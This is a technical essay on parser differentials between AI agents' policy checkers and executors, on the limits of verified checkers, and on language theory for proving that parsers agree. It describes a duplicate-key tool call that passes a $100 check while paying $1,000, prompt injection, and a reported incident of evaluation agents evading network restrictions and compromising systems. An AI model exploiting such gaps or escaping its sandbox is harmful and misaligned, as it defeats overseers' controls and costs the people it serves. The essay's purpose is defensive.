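# Parser differentials between checked and executed tool calls in AI agents

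## How model text becomes an action, and what a verified policy covers

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that acts on what the model writes. The model produces only text, so to take an action, such as paying a refund or running a shell command, it writes a *tool call*, a request to run a named function with given arguments. The ordinary software around the model, called its *scaffold* or harness, reads this text, runs tools and returns their results. A careful deployment adds a *policy checker*, which allows or denies each call before it runs. The *executor* is whatever carries out an allowed call.

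The checker and the executor often parse the call separately. A component's *reading* is the structured call it gets by parsing the text it receives. A *parser differential* occurs when two components get different readings from the same input. The checker can then approve a small refund while the executor pays a large one, even if every rule in the checker is provably correct.

### The path of one call

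Suppose a shop gives its support agent a tool, `refund(order_id, amount)`, with the amount in whole dollars. The policy limits each call to $100, and the developers of the checker have proved that it enforces this limit. Such tools are common. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* gives issuing refunds as an example of what a tool might do, and the sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* limits the amount a tool can refund.

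A call to this tool crosses several *hops*, points where one component writes the call out and the next parses it. Products divide the work differently, but a typical path looks like this:

| Component | What it parses | What it writes out |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server (runs the model) | The model's raw text | A tool name and arguments, as separate fields |
| Provider interface (the web service developers call) | The server's fields | A JSON message, often sent in fragments |
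| Client library | The message or its fragments | An object in the application's memory |
| Scaffold | The arguments, if they are still text | A request to the checker, and later one to the executor |
| Policy checker | Its request | Allow or deny |
| Executor | Its own request | A database update, a web request or a command line |
| Shell, for commands | The command line | A list of separate strings |
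| Program, for commands | Those strings | The effect |

A customer returns a ten-dollar item from order A17, and the model writes:

```
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A17", "amount": 10}}
```

A model from another family might write `[refund(order_id='A17', amount=10)]`, in Python-like syntax. vLLM is an open-source inference server whose documentation, *Tool Calling*, covers more than twenty parsers for such formats. The operator picks one with a start-up option. In strict mode, the server restricts the model's output during generation so that the arguments fit the tool's declared schema. In automatic mode without strict mode, vLLM extracts the call from free text, and the arguments may be malformed or break the schema. Some Llama models, for instance, write a string containing a list instead of the list itself.

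The provider interface then wraps the call in a message of its own. OpenAI sends the arguments as JSON inside a string:

```
"arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A17\", \"amount\": 10}"
```

The application has to parse twice here, first to remove the outer quoting and get text, then to turn that text into an object. OpenAI's sample code uses each language's standard JSON parser for the second pass, so Python and Go applications run different parsers on the same string.

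Streaming adds a step between the model's text and the action. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* explains that the company's API sends tool arguments as text fragments, which the client library joins and parses after the last one arrives. By default, the server validates each argument before sending it. Developers can turn this validation off for a given tool to reduce delay, but the joined text may then be invalid JSON. A response can also reach its length limit partway through an argument. Anthropic then leaves the developer to choose whether to send a new request or repair the partial input, which would mean that something other than the model writes part of the call.

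By the time the call reaches the rules of a policy checker, it is a typed value:

```
tool       refund
order_id   "A17"    (String)
amount     10       (Long, a whole number)
```

AWS's *Schema constraints* describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls against policies written in Cedar. The gateway derives Cedar types from the tool's declaration, so a JSON integer becomes a Long and a JSON number becomes a Decimal. A rule can then refer directly to an argument such as an amount, without specifying the braces or quotation marks in the JSON text.

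Many executors turn the value back into text. If the shop's refund tool is a command-line program, the executor builds something like `refund-cli --order A17 --amount 10`, where the number 10 is two characters again. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) count five hops on a command's path. The scaffold serializes the arguments; a host wrapper, the code that launches the shell, passes the command on; the shell parses it; the operating system gives the program its *argument vector*, the list of separate strings a program receives when it starts; and the program parses those strings again. Some agents send commands without a structured call. *QuoteBench* (2026), a test of shell quoting, distinguishes "raw" replies, which run directly as shell text, from "native" ones, where the scaffold extracts a command field from a tool call. Its survey of six public agent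 systems found both in use.

Before the model's next turn, a template on the server writes earlier calls and their results back into the prompt as text. The prompt therefore contains a new rendering of the refund call, which may differ from what the executor received.

### What the proof is about

A formally verified policy checker comes with a mathematical proof that its decisions obey a stated rule, and a computer has checked each step of that proof. Tests cover the inputs someone tried. A proof covers every input of the kind named in the theorem, and for the refund tool the theorem might be:

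> For every order *o* and every integer *n*, if check(refund(*o*, *n*)) = allow, then *n* ≤ 100.

Here *n* is any integer. The theorem holds however the integer reached the checker, so it does not establish whether the parser supplied the right one.

Developers have good reasons to state the policy in terms of parsed values rather than text. "At most 100" has a settled meaning for numbers, whereas alphabetical order puts the text "1000" before "20". JSON also allows extra spaces and any order of fields, so a rule about text would have to handle many spellings of the same value. A theorem about text would need a mathematical model of the parser that specifies exactly how text maps to values.

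That model is often missing. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon's engineers wrote simple models of Cedar's decision engine in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved, among other things, that a request fails if any "forbid" rule matches it or if no "permit" rule does. The production engine is separate Rust code, which they compare with the Lean models on millions of random inputs. The parsers, over 4,000 lines of Rust, have no Lean model, because Lean lacked library support for generating parsers and it was unclear what the engineers could prove about one. They tested the parsers instead, and a test that prints a policy and parses it again exposed six bugs. Cedar's policy parser doesn't read tool calls, but a parser for tool calls poses the same difficulty.

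A newer system built for agents has the same verification boundary. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each proposed call against a policy written in Lean. The checker receives the call already structured as a tool and its arguments. The theorem states that if the checker returns "allow", then the call, the evidence from the shop's or airline's own records, and the history of earlier events together satisfy the policy. The guarantee holds only if the adapter that gathers the evidence reports it faithfully and every consequential call passes through the checker.

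Components like that adapter belong to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for a proved guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. The trusted base also includes the match between the written rule and what its owner wanted. In the refund example from AWS, the stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule tests for an amount below 500, so the checker denies a refund of exactly $500. A proof that the engine evaluates rules correctly would not fix this mistake.

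### Two parsers, two amounts

Parser differentials are older than AI agents. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, models a differential as two parsers that accept the same valid input but build different structures from it. Researchers usually credit the idea to a study of the certificates that identify websites, though Ali and Smith trace cases back to 2000. One of their cases closely resembles a checked tool call. Android used one parser to verify an app package and another to extract its files. The verifier read a length field as a signed number, so it could mistake a large length for a negative one and verify different bytes from those the extractor unpacked.

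For the refund tool, suppose the arguments arrive with the amount written twice, which JSON permits:

```
{"order_id": "A17", "amount": 10, "amount": 1000}
```

When a key is repeated, most JSON parsers keep the last copy. *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), an article by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that Go's standard parser does this, but that seven of the 49 parsers in an earlier comparison keep the first. If the checker uses one of those seven, it reads the amount as 10 and allows the call. An executor that keeps the last copy then pays 1,000. The theorem about the limit still holds, because the checker decided correctly about 10.

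If the parsers are swapped, the checker gets 1,000 and denies a call that would have paid 10, which is a nuisance but not a loss. In either case, the remedy is to reject any input that repeats a name. Trail of Bits recommend this as the default for all such parsers, and the Go YAML parser they examined already does it.

### Accident and provocation

Components can read the same tool call differently without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues collected 47,828 shell calls that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had run on Windows during normal work at a company. They replayed the calls without executing them and compared what each hop received with what the agent had sent. They focused on 11,982 "exposed" calls, which had features such as embedded code, backslashes or great length. Of these, 1,199 changed on the way, which is 10.0% of the exposed calls and about 2.5% of all the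 calls collected.

Of the exposed calls made through Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0% did not arrive intact. The usual cause was a wrapper that merged pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7% of those cases the wrong action ran with no reported error. On Linux, all 4,012 calls by nine developers arrived intact because the agents passed the command to the shell as a single argument. The fault therefore lay in how the software launched the shell. The study did not include a policy checker, but one that read the call as the agent sent it would have approved a different command from the one that ran.

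Someone can provoke a disagreement by looking for an input that two parsers interpret differently. Trail of Bits reports that it found ways to bypass login checks in several clients' systems, where an authorization service parsed one action from a request and the service that forwarded the request parsed another. With an agent, an attacker does not need direct access to the tool and can influence the text of the call by planting instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

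The model may also be the source of an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating it as an untrusted component that may attack the trusted base. On this view, the base's interfaces should withstand anything the model sends, much as an operating system must survive requests from a hostile program. The paper discusses an incident that gives this position some support. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, with some safeguards disabled and no outsider directing them, agents used a shared package service to get around network restrictions, then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not involve a parser differential, but it is a reason to doubt that odd input from a model is always accidental.

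When parser differentials arise by accident, the rate at which calls in ordinary traffic change between checking and execution is a fair guide to the harm. That rate is nearly useless when an attacker provokes them, because the attacker can repeatedly send an input that appears only once in a billion normal calls. Defending against attackers therefore requires the checker and the executor to agree on every input that the executor accepts.

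### Failures that look similar

A model can choose the wrong action even when every component reads the call the same way. For example, it might refund 90 dollars on an order that does not qualify. The checker is meant to catch such calls, as far as its rules cover them. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, Sankar and colleagues found that five Qwen models executed at least 33 calls forbidden by the written policy when unguarded, and none with the checker in place.

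People and tools often confuse failures caused by the agent's model with failures caused by the path between the model and execution. Yang and colleagues examined 102 failed commands from their recordings for which they had a reliable verdict on the cause. The path had caused 56 of them. A language model that judged the same failures from the agent's transcript attributed 97 to the agent's model. The transcript contained the call and its result, but not what each hop on the path had received.

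A tool can also depart from its documentation. Suppose the refund tool is documented as paying the stated amount, but its code adds the shipping cost. The checker and the executor both read the amount as 10, and the customer receives 16. Someone has to correct the tool or write the policy around what it actually does, since better parsing would not help. Real cases can be harder to classify. Yang and colleagues tested servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. One server for fetching web pages turned a backslash in an address into a forward slash and reported success, but its tool description did not mention the change. To classify such a case, a defender can log the arguments that the tool's function receives. If they differ from the checker's reading, the call changed before it reached the function, and if they match,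 the defect is in the tool.

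## Stating what must hold, and finding where a proof begins

In the refund example with two amounts, the proof about the checker was correct, but the shop still paid $1,000 because the executor read the call differently. If we treat the two readings as separate functions, we can state what the proof was missing and look for it in published proofs.

### The agreement condition

Let *b* be the bytes that carry a tool call. The checker parses them into a call, *g*(*b*), and the executor derives its own call, *e*(*b*). The function *e* includes everything done to the bytes before the call takes effect, such as a wrapper merging backslashes. If either component rejects the input, its result is ⊥, meaning "no call". The policy is a set *P* of permitted calls, here all refunds of at most $100.

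A call runs when the checker allows it and the executor does not reject it. A verified checker allows only calls in *P*, so its proof gives:

> If anything runs on input *b*, then *g*(*b*) is in *P*.

The shop's owner wants a statement about the money that leaves the account:

> If anything runs on input *b*, then *e*(*b*) is in *P*.

More proofs about the checker's rules will not turn one statement into the other. That takes a fact about the two parsers, the *agreement condition*:

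> For every *b* that the checker allows, either *e*(*b*) = *g*(*b*) or *e*(*b*) = ⊥.

Suppose something runs on *b*. The checker must have allowed *b*, so *g*(*b*) is in *P*. The executor did not reject *b*, so *e*(*b*) = *g*(*b*) by the agreement condition, and therefore *e*(*b*) is in *P*. The argument does not depend on what *P* contains, so a team that establishes agreement once can change the refund limit without examining the parsers again.

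A weaker condition is also enough:

> For every *b* that the checker allows, either *e*(*b*) is in *P* or *e*(*b*) = ⊥.

Under the weaker condition, the readings may differ as long as the policy permits what the executor does. If the checker reads 10 and the executor reads 90, the $100 limit still holds. This condition is useful for fields that no rule mentions, such as a free-text note attached to the refund. But it depends on the policy, so the same input violates it if the owner lowers the limit to $50. Requiring it for every possible policy means requiring the readings to agree, because a policy might permit only *g*(*b*). The weaker condition also allows the shop to pay $90 when the checker approved $10, which is a bug even though it breaks no rule.

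A similar problem arises when web servers determine where a request ends. A request can give its length as a byte count, or it can arrive in chunks that mark their own end. Two servers that use different methods on the same request put the boundary in different places. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) proves that every parser in a fixed class finds the same boundary if the request uses at most one of these methods, in its standard form. The paper's result about servers that disagree assumes that no component rewrites the request between them. Agent software routinely rewrites calls, so *e* has to include the whole path.

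Equality must also cover the tool that a name refers to. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the prompt was the only protection against a change of tool release. The calls had safe, explicit arguments, yet nine of the 16 completed calls reached a different release from the one whose schema the model had seen. If the checker and the executor resolve `refund` to different code, the calls are not equal even when their arguments match.

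### When one component rejects

The agreement condition permits the executor to reject anything. The possible outcomes are:

| Checker | Executor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allows call *c* | Reads *c* | The checked call runs |
| Allows call *c* | Reads a different call | An unchecked call runs |
| Allows call *c* | Rejects | Nothing runs |
| Denies, or cannot parse | Receives nothing | Nothing runs |

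Only the second row can break the policy. *Certified Splitting* (2026), which compares programs that divide text into tokens, distinguishes the corresponding cases. Its auditor looks for inputs that both programs accept but divide differently, and for inputs that only one of them accepts. When only one side accepts a checked tool call, the problem is availability, since a legitimate refund may fail and someone then has to send it again.

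This holds only under some conditions. The checker must deny whatever it cannot parse. If it treats unreadable input as containing nothing to forbid, something can run without any permitted *g*(*b*), and the proved statement no longer describes the system. The executor must reject malformed input before running any of it. A shell that runs a script line by line may carry out five commands before it finds a syntax error in the sixth, and then *e*(*b*) is those five commands, not ⊥. Doing nothing must also be safe, as it is when the call would issue a refund but not when it would shut off an overheating pump.

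LEANGUARD, the Lean-based checker from Sankar and colleagues, stopped 1,702 calls on the simulated customer service benchmark. Faults in the software that prepares calls for the checker caused 72 of these rejections, all involving the precision of prices. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LEANGUARD stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do, including 2,728 general shell commands.

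Such refusals were seldom the first obstacle to useful work. Agents solved 1,918 harmless DTap tasks without the checker but failed them with it. In 103 of these, LEANGUARD's first intervention was to refuse a call it could not fully evaluate. In 1,802, it was to refuse a patient registration or a change for which the deployment had issued no permission. However, the deployment allowed almost no changes, so many tasks ended before the agent could make a call that was harder to evaluate. Such calls might block more tasks under a more permissive policy.

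### When the policy has memory

So far the policy has judged each call alone. Suppose the shop adds a cap of $2,000 on each day's refunds. The checker now keeps a ledger of the refunds it has allowed and denies any call that would take the total over the cap. One input with two amounts arrives in the morning, followed by ordinary refunds of $100 each:

| Event | Total in the checker's ledger | Total paid |
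|---|---|---|
| Call that the checker reads as 10 and the executor as 1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Ten ordinary refunds | $1,010 | $2,000 |
| Nine more ordinary refunds | $1,910 | $2,900 |

Both components read all nineteen ordinary calls identically, and each call is within the $100 limit. The last nine still break the cap because an earlier call, possibly hours old, left the checker with an incorrect ledger. Testing any of those nine calls would reveal no disagreement between the components.

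The weaker condition is also insufficient when the checker keeps a ledger of past payments and the condition is applied only to the $100 limit on each payment. If the checker reads $10 and the executor reads $90, every payment is within that limit, but after 23 calls the ledger shows $230 and the shop has paid $2,070.

Let *s* be the total in the ledger and *t* the total paid. If the checker and executor read the same amount from every call, *s* stays equal to *t*, provided the ledger also accounts for rejections. A spending cap only requires that *s* never fall below *t*. Suppose *s* ≥ *t* before a call, and the checker reads an amount at least as large as the one the executor pays. The checker allows the call only if *s* plus the amount it read is within the cap. The new total paid is no larger than that sum, so it is also within the cap. By induction, the cap holds all day. If the checker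 reads more than the executor pays, the only effect is that it may stop refunds early.

When a rule depends on an earlier event, a rejection by the executor can affect safety unless it is reported to the checker. For example, LEANGUARD's policy language can require an agent to look up a flight's details before cancelling it. If the ledger lists a lookup that the executor rejected, the checker may allow the cancellation even though the lookup never happened.

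LEANGUARD records a reservation before the tool runs and afterwards records the outcome as success, failure or unknown. An operation with an unknown outcome keeps its reservation and any quota it used, and the system does not retry it automatically. This settles how to count a call that may not have run, but it does not establish how much the executor paid.

The payment system's own record is a better source for the day's total. LEANGUARD takes a fresh snapshot of the shop's data before each decision, so a policy could read the total from that snapshot. However, the facts LEANGUARD recorded when it dispatched earlier calls stay fixed so that later tool output cannot replace them. This protects the history from planted text, but it would also preserve a misreading. *APPA* (2026), a system that controls how information flows through agents, lets deployments register outside components that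 keep spending totals and counts them as part of the trusted base.

### An arbitrary source of typed actions

A reader can find where a proof begins by identifying the variable that its theorem quantifies over, and then the code that produces values of that variable in the running system. The proof does not cover anything that happens to the input before that code finishes.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved a safety property of PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They verified its dispatch loop, which takes each action and sends it to the right handler. They worked in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and made no assumption about how the model behaves. In the Dafny code, the model is a method with no body, whose declaration in outline is:

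```
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(...) returns (action: Action)
```

Without a function body to examine, the verifier must allow for any value of type `Action`. The proof therefore applies equally to a foolish model, a hostile one and a random number generator. In PocketFlow, the type has four variants. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take only a limited number of steps.

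The soundness theorem relates two state machines. One is an abstract model of safe behaviour, and the other is an operational model of the framework. Each takes a typed action, moves to a new state and emits an event, which may be "no effect" if the machine refuses the action. The theorem has two premises:

- **Safety of the abstract machine.** Every step satisfies the policy, for every possible sequence of actions.
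- **Refinement.** The machines start in matching states. For each step of the operational machine, the abstract machine has a step on the same action that leads to a matching event and state. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, the operational step satisfies the concrete policy.

It follows that every step of the operational machine obeys the policy, no matter what chose the actions. For any run of the operational machine, we can feed the same actions to the abstract machine and find a matching step each time. The resulting abstract run is safe by the first premise, and refinement implies that each operational step is safe too. Dafny checked this argument and the premises for PocketFlow.

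Both machines receive the same typed action, and bytes appear nowhere in the theorem. In the deployed system, Dafny compiles the verified code to Python, and the method without a body becomes a call to a shim, a small piece of unverified connecting code. The shim gets actions from a provider that the developer supplies. Moon and Varshney trust the shim, the provider and the parser of raw model output "only to supply elements of Action". A parser that misreads 1,000 as 10 would meet this requirement, because a refund of 10 is a valid action. Their tests of the compiled code also started after parsing, with streams of permitted and forbidden action values.

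Whether such a misreading matters depends on how the value reaches the executor. If the framework passes the same typed value it checked to the payment function, the shop pays $10 whatever the model wrote. The checker and the executor share one reading, so the theorem applies to the payment actually made. If a tool turns the value back into text, or the executor returns to the original bytes, their agreement has to be established separately.

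A corollary extends the theorem to the real world if each externally visible effect of the running system is represented by some event in the model. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect-faithfulness. They describe its failure as a bypass, in which an effect occurs outside the modelled interface, for example through a direct network call. A parser differential involves no bypass, because the refund goes through the proper tool, but the event records 10 while $1,000 leaves the account. To exclude this case, "represented" must mean that the event and the effect have the same arguments, which is the agreement condition again.

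PocketFlow's rule for reading files is proved only for the text of a path: every recorded path starts with the same characters as the workspace folder's path. An operating system also interprets parent-directory segments and links, so a path that starts with those characters may still lead outside the folder. The surrounding code can prevent this by resolving the path completely before the comparison and then opening the resolved path. Otherwise, the theorem can hold even when the file is outside the workspace.

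A theorem can also fail to cover the calls that matter. Language models wrote the PocketFlow specifications in a pipeline with three automatic quality checks. One test program kept a list of the documents it had read, but the safety template had no field for such a list. In one mode, the pipeline produced a specification in which the list of tool calls was always empty. The statement that every recorded tool call is on the allowlist was then true only because there were no recorded calls. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three quality checks. Moon and Varshney report this failure and propose another check that the list can be non-empty.

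### A context that an adapter builds

Sankar and colleagues define a decision context as a call together with its evidence and history. LEANGUARD's checker allows a context when at least one permit rule holds, every requirement holds, no forbid rule holds, and no rule causes an error when evaluated. The researchers proved that, for every context, the checker's decision matches a separate definition of what the rules mean, written in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events.

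An adapter outside the proof builds the context. It validates the arguments and looks up facts in the shop's records, using its own reading of the call to decide which facts to fetch. Suppose an input names two orders, and the checker's side reads A17, which belongs to the customer, while the executor reads B52, which belongs to someone else. The adapter looks up A17 and correctly reports that the customer owns it. The theorem is also true, but the executor refunds B52.

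Asking the customer to confirm does not solve this problem. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to an exact action, its arguments and the details shown to the customer, so that approval of one change cannot authorize another. This defends well against an agent that changes its request after approval. But the details on the screen come from the checker's reading of the call, so the customer sees and confirms A17 even if the tool reads a different value.

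Sankar and colleagues also replayed the recorded histories in Lean and reproduced all 7,720 of the live checker's decisions. This is good evidence that the deployed decision procedure matches its Lean definition. The replay started from recorded calls that had already been parsed, so it would have given the same result even if an executor had read different amounts than the checker did.

### Verification that rules can work

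"Verified" may refer to something other than a theorem about decisions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, and a gate that then evaluates `CHECK(tool, args, facts)` before each call. The paper uses "static verification" to mean comparing each rule with the declared tools, before any call arrives, to establish whether the rule can work at all. One candidate rule, for example, blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the login tools. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer.

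These checks found real defects, but they do not establish that an executed call is permitted. The gate's input is already split into a tool name and arguments, so the gate starts after the parser, as the other two systems do.

One defect was a mismatched argument name. A rule meant to stop messages to unknown people read an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool takes `recipients`, so the rule never fired. Yu and colleagues tested such rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the data an agent reads contains planted instructions. Without a check for mismatched names, attacks succeeded through an executed call in 14.3% of Slack trials, 2.1% of travel trials and 7.3% of workspace trials. With the check, the rates were 0.0%, 0.7% and 0.0%.

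The Slack result is the clearest, because its two rule sets differed only in this repair. The travel and workspace rules also came from separate compilations, which may explain part of the change there. The repair replaced the faulty rule with a broader one, which reduced success on harmless Slack tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

In this case, the gate and the tool received the same fields, but the rule referred to one that did not exist, so the failure was not a parsing error. The agreement condition therefore has to hold for the values that rules use as well as for the parser's output. One remedy is to compare the argument names in every rule with the tool's declaration. Another is to deny a call when an argument that a rule needs is missing, as LEANGUARD does by treating missing data as an error. In NOMOS, a missing fact blocks the call if the rule is a precondition but lets it through if the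 rule is a prohibition.

The ledger in NOMOS can also be false without any parsing error. Its gate collects facts from the user's messages and from structured fields in tool results, and it trusts those fields. In the banking policy, the agent may pay anyone who appears in the account's transaction history. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could become a known counterparty by sending the user an unsolicited payment. The benchmark's attacks cannot create such a record, so the measured success rates do not cover this attack.

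### From typed actions to bytes

In one respect, a proof over "every typed action" covers every byte string a model can write. For any byte string *b*, *g*(*b*) is either a typed action or ⊥, and the proof applies to every typed action, so the checker's decision is right for its own reading of *b*. The same is true of *Tether* (2026), another policy engine for agents, whose safety theorem covers action sequences of any length.

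The theorem does not extend to *e*(*b*), because many byte strings produce the same typed action. A checker that keeps the first copy of a repeated name reads all three of these as a refund of 10 on order A17:

```
{"order_id": "A17", "amount": 10}
{"amount": 10,    "order_id": "A17"}
{"order_id": "A17", "amount": 10, "amount": 1000}
```

The three strings are a single case in the proof, but an executor that keeps the last copy of a repeated field pays 10 for each of the first two and 1,000 for the third. For the checker and executor to agree, the executor must treat all strings that the checker parses to the same typed action alike, except those it rejects. A theorem about typed actions cannot express this requirement because it cannot refer to the strings.

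Suppose the arbitrary source emitted bytes instead:

```
method {:extern} GetBytesFromLLM(...) returns (b: seq<byte>)
```

The verified code would then have to include the checker's parser and a grammar that specifies how to handle cases such as repeated names, oversized numbers and truncated text. The verifier could prove that *g* parses every valid input according to this grammar and rejects all other input.

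The conclusion would still be about *g*(*b*). Extending it to *e*(*b*) requires either a proof about the executor's parser or an assumption that the executor follows the same grammar on every string the checker allows. Starting the proof at bytes makes that assumption much more precise. A tester can try to refute "this executor follows this grammar" with a single string, whereas "the shim supplies an action" is almost impossible to violate.

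Some verified access checks already begin this way. Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, use a verified parser to allow or deny web requests. Their proof covers all values of the bytes that the parser reads, but it depends on the proof tools, the code that copies bytes into place and the user's session data being correct. It does not cover the behaviour of the application behind the check, so it does not establish that the application reads the request the same way.

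### Is this only the usual trusted base?

People who build verified systems may find this unremarkable, since every proof relies on assumptions it doesn't prove, and may see a parser as one more component to review and test. *Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying distributed systems, assumes that its model of the environment includes every behaviour of the real components below its input and output library, such as the operating system, the hardware and the network. Moon and Varshney compare the limits of their work with those of seL4, a verified operating system kernel whose proof excludes hardware faults, and they list the parser and the shim among the parts they trust.

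The record of CompCert, a verified C compiler, supports this objection. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found that none of the known problems were in the verified parts, and that CompCert's releases had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. A system can evidently be very reliable even if some of its code is unproved. But the paper also found that most of the bugs were in the compiler's last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions and has no proof. A scaffold does a similar job when it prints a checked call as a command line for another program to read.

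The reply to the objection is that compilers and tool-call parsers differ in who controls their input. A compiler usually processes source code from people who want the program to work, so its good record is a fair guide to the next compilation. A tool-call parser also receives text that an attacker may have shaped, and a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how it will handle that text.

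This has gone wrong in security products. Iammongkol and colleagues classify four vulnerabilities in firewall products as "errors of reading, not errors of deciding". In one, two layers of Palo Alto's management interface normalised a web address differently, which let outsiders bypass the login. In another, a flaw in how Cisco's firewall normalised addresses provided a way around the fix for a flaw found in the same component seven years earlier. These examples show that the problem recurs, but four chosen cases cannot show how common it is.

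Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because the remaining assumption concerns ordinary deterministic code. This is true of the theorem, and a more capable model does not create new disagreements between two fixed parsers. But it may find existing ones sooner, so the risk from an unverified second parser can grow even if the code does not change.

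The objection therefore holds for some parts of the trusted base but not others, and a list of trusted parts does not show which. *Agenra* (2026), an authorization language with a verified core, lists its JSON transport alongside the Lean compiler, and *APPA* lists schema validators alongside its core engine. A reviewer can sort these parts by the input they read. Ordinary testing and a good record may be enough for a tool that processes only the developers' own files. For a component that reads text shaped by the model, the reviewer should ask for a written agreement condition that names the executor and its version, and for evidence from inputs chosen to break it. That evidence is unnecessary where the executor takes the checker's typed value directly and never parses it again.

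## What language theory says about checking that parsers agree

The agreement condition covers every input the checker allows, which is far more than anyone can test. Ideally, a reviewer could use an algorithm to determine whether two parsers ever disagree. Computer scientists have established which kinds of format such an algorithm can exist for, and a group of security researchers has based design advice on their results, under the name *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec. Its premise, set out in LangSec's *Language-theoretic Security*, is that software should treat its valid inputs as a formal language and its input-handling code as a recognizer for that language.

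### Languages, grammars and recognizers

In this theory, a *language* is a set of strings, such as all the byte strings that are valid refund calls. A *grammar* is a finite list of rules that generates exactly those strings, and a *recognizer* is a program that accepts them and rejects everything else. A parser is a recognizer that also returns the structure of the string, usually as a tree. The following grammar describes refund calls with their fields in a fixed order, where `|` means "or" and `*` means "any number of":

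```
call   = '{"order_id":"' order '","amount":' amount '}'
order  = letter digit digit
amount = '0' | nonzero digit*
```

In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars by the kinds of rule they allow. Each class corresponds to recognizers with a certain kind of memory, and later work refined his list:

| Class | Memory the recognizer needs | Example | Can an algorithm decide whether any two grammars generate the same strings? |
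|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount | The refund grammar above | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | A stack, with one possible move at each step | JSON, with its nested objects and lists | Yes |
| Context-free | A stack, with guesses allowed | Any text followed by its mirror image | No |
| Context-sensitive | An amount proportional to the input's length | Any text followed by an exact copy | No |
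| Turing-complete | Unlimited | Input that is itself a program | No |

A stack is a pile of symbols from which a program can read and remove only the top one. It suits nested data because the bracket that opened last has to close first. In *Seventy Years of Parsing*, Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith classify web addresses as regular, JSON as deterministic context-free, and both HTTP/1.1 requests and Google's binary format Protocol Buffers as beyond context-free.

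*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) draws two principles from this classification. First, a format should not need a more powerful parser than its purpose requires, because an attacker who exploits the parser gains the use of its computing power. Second, components that exchange messages are secure only if their parsers perform equivalent computations, so designers should choose formats that allow this equivalence to be checked.

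*The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) turns the advice into a list of seven input-handling errors. One is "shotgun parsing", in which a program scatters its input checks through the code that acts on the input. A refund tool does this if it reads the order number, marks the order as returned, and only then finds that the amount is malformed. The remedy is to check that the whole input is valid before acting on any of it. The list also includes incomplete specifications, fields that serve two purposes, and the processing of invalid input.

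Momot and colleagues examined 47 vulnerabilities from January 2015 to June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. They estimated that avoiding the seven errors would have prevented 35 of the vulnerabilities. They attributed 13 of those 35 to shotgun parsing and 11 to invalid input. These figures depend on their judgement of each report.

### Which comparisons an algorithm can make

Regular formats are easy to compare because a recognizer with a fixed amount of memory can handle them, and such a recognizer has finitely many states. If the checker's recognizer has *m* states and the executor's has *n*, there are at most *mn* combinations. An algorithm starts both recognizers together, follows every possible next byte, and records each combination it reaches. If only one recognizer would accept in some combination, the bytes that led there are an input on which they disagree. If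 the algorithm runs out of new combinations without finding a disagreement, the two accept the same strings. A team that can describe its tool calls with a grammar like the one above can therefore determine whether its checker and executor accept the same calls.

A stack can grow without limit, so for deterministic context-free formats this search might never end. According to Ali and Smith, it was not known whether any algorithm could make the comparison until 1997, when Géraud Sénizergues proved that one exists. Momot and colleagues recommend this class as the upper limit for input formats, largely because of his result, although they concede that it is "hardly practical" for developers to verify parsers this way. For a team choosing a format based on JSON, the theorem shows that the comparison is possible in principle but does not provide a usable tool.

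A team might also want to check that the executor accepts every call in the checker's narrower format, since otherwise some legitimate refunds will fail. Sassaman and colleagues note that no algorithm can do this for all deterministic context-free grammars. An algorithm can do it for *visibly pushdown* languages, a smaller class in which each symbol alone determines whether the recognizer adds to the stack, removes from it or leaves it unchanged. This follows from properties that Lucas and colleagues list, provided both grammars treat each symbol the same way. JSON belongs to this class once a first pass has turned each quoted string into a single symbol, so that brackets inside strings don't count.

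No algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars are equivalent for every possible pair, though someone may still prove that a particular pair is. A search through all strings in order of length would eventually find any disagreement, but it would run forever if there were none. Having only one parse tree for each string is not enough for a grammar to avoid this problem. Sassaman and colleagues mistakenly treat all such grammars as deterministic, but *Systematic Parsing of X.509* (Barenghi, Mainardi and Pelosi, 2018) correctly states that only some of them are. A team can check its own grammar by giving it to a standard generator of deterministic parsers and seeing whether the tool reports a conflict.

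Some formats let the input contain a program. A scaffold that receives `refund(order_id='A17', amount=10)` could evaluate each argument as Python, so the amount could be the result of any computation. No algorithm can decide in general whether two such evaluators always produce the same amount, or even whether an evaluation will finish. The scaffold can avoid this problem by accepting only literal numbers and strings, which brings the format back into a simpler class. Shell commands are harder to restrict, partly because how a shell parses them can depend on its state at run time.

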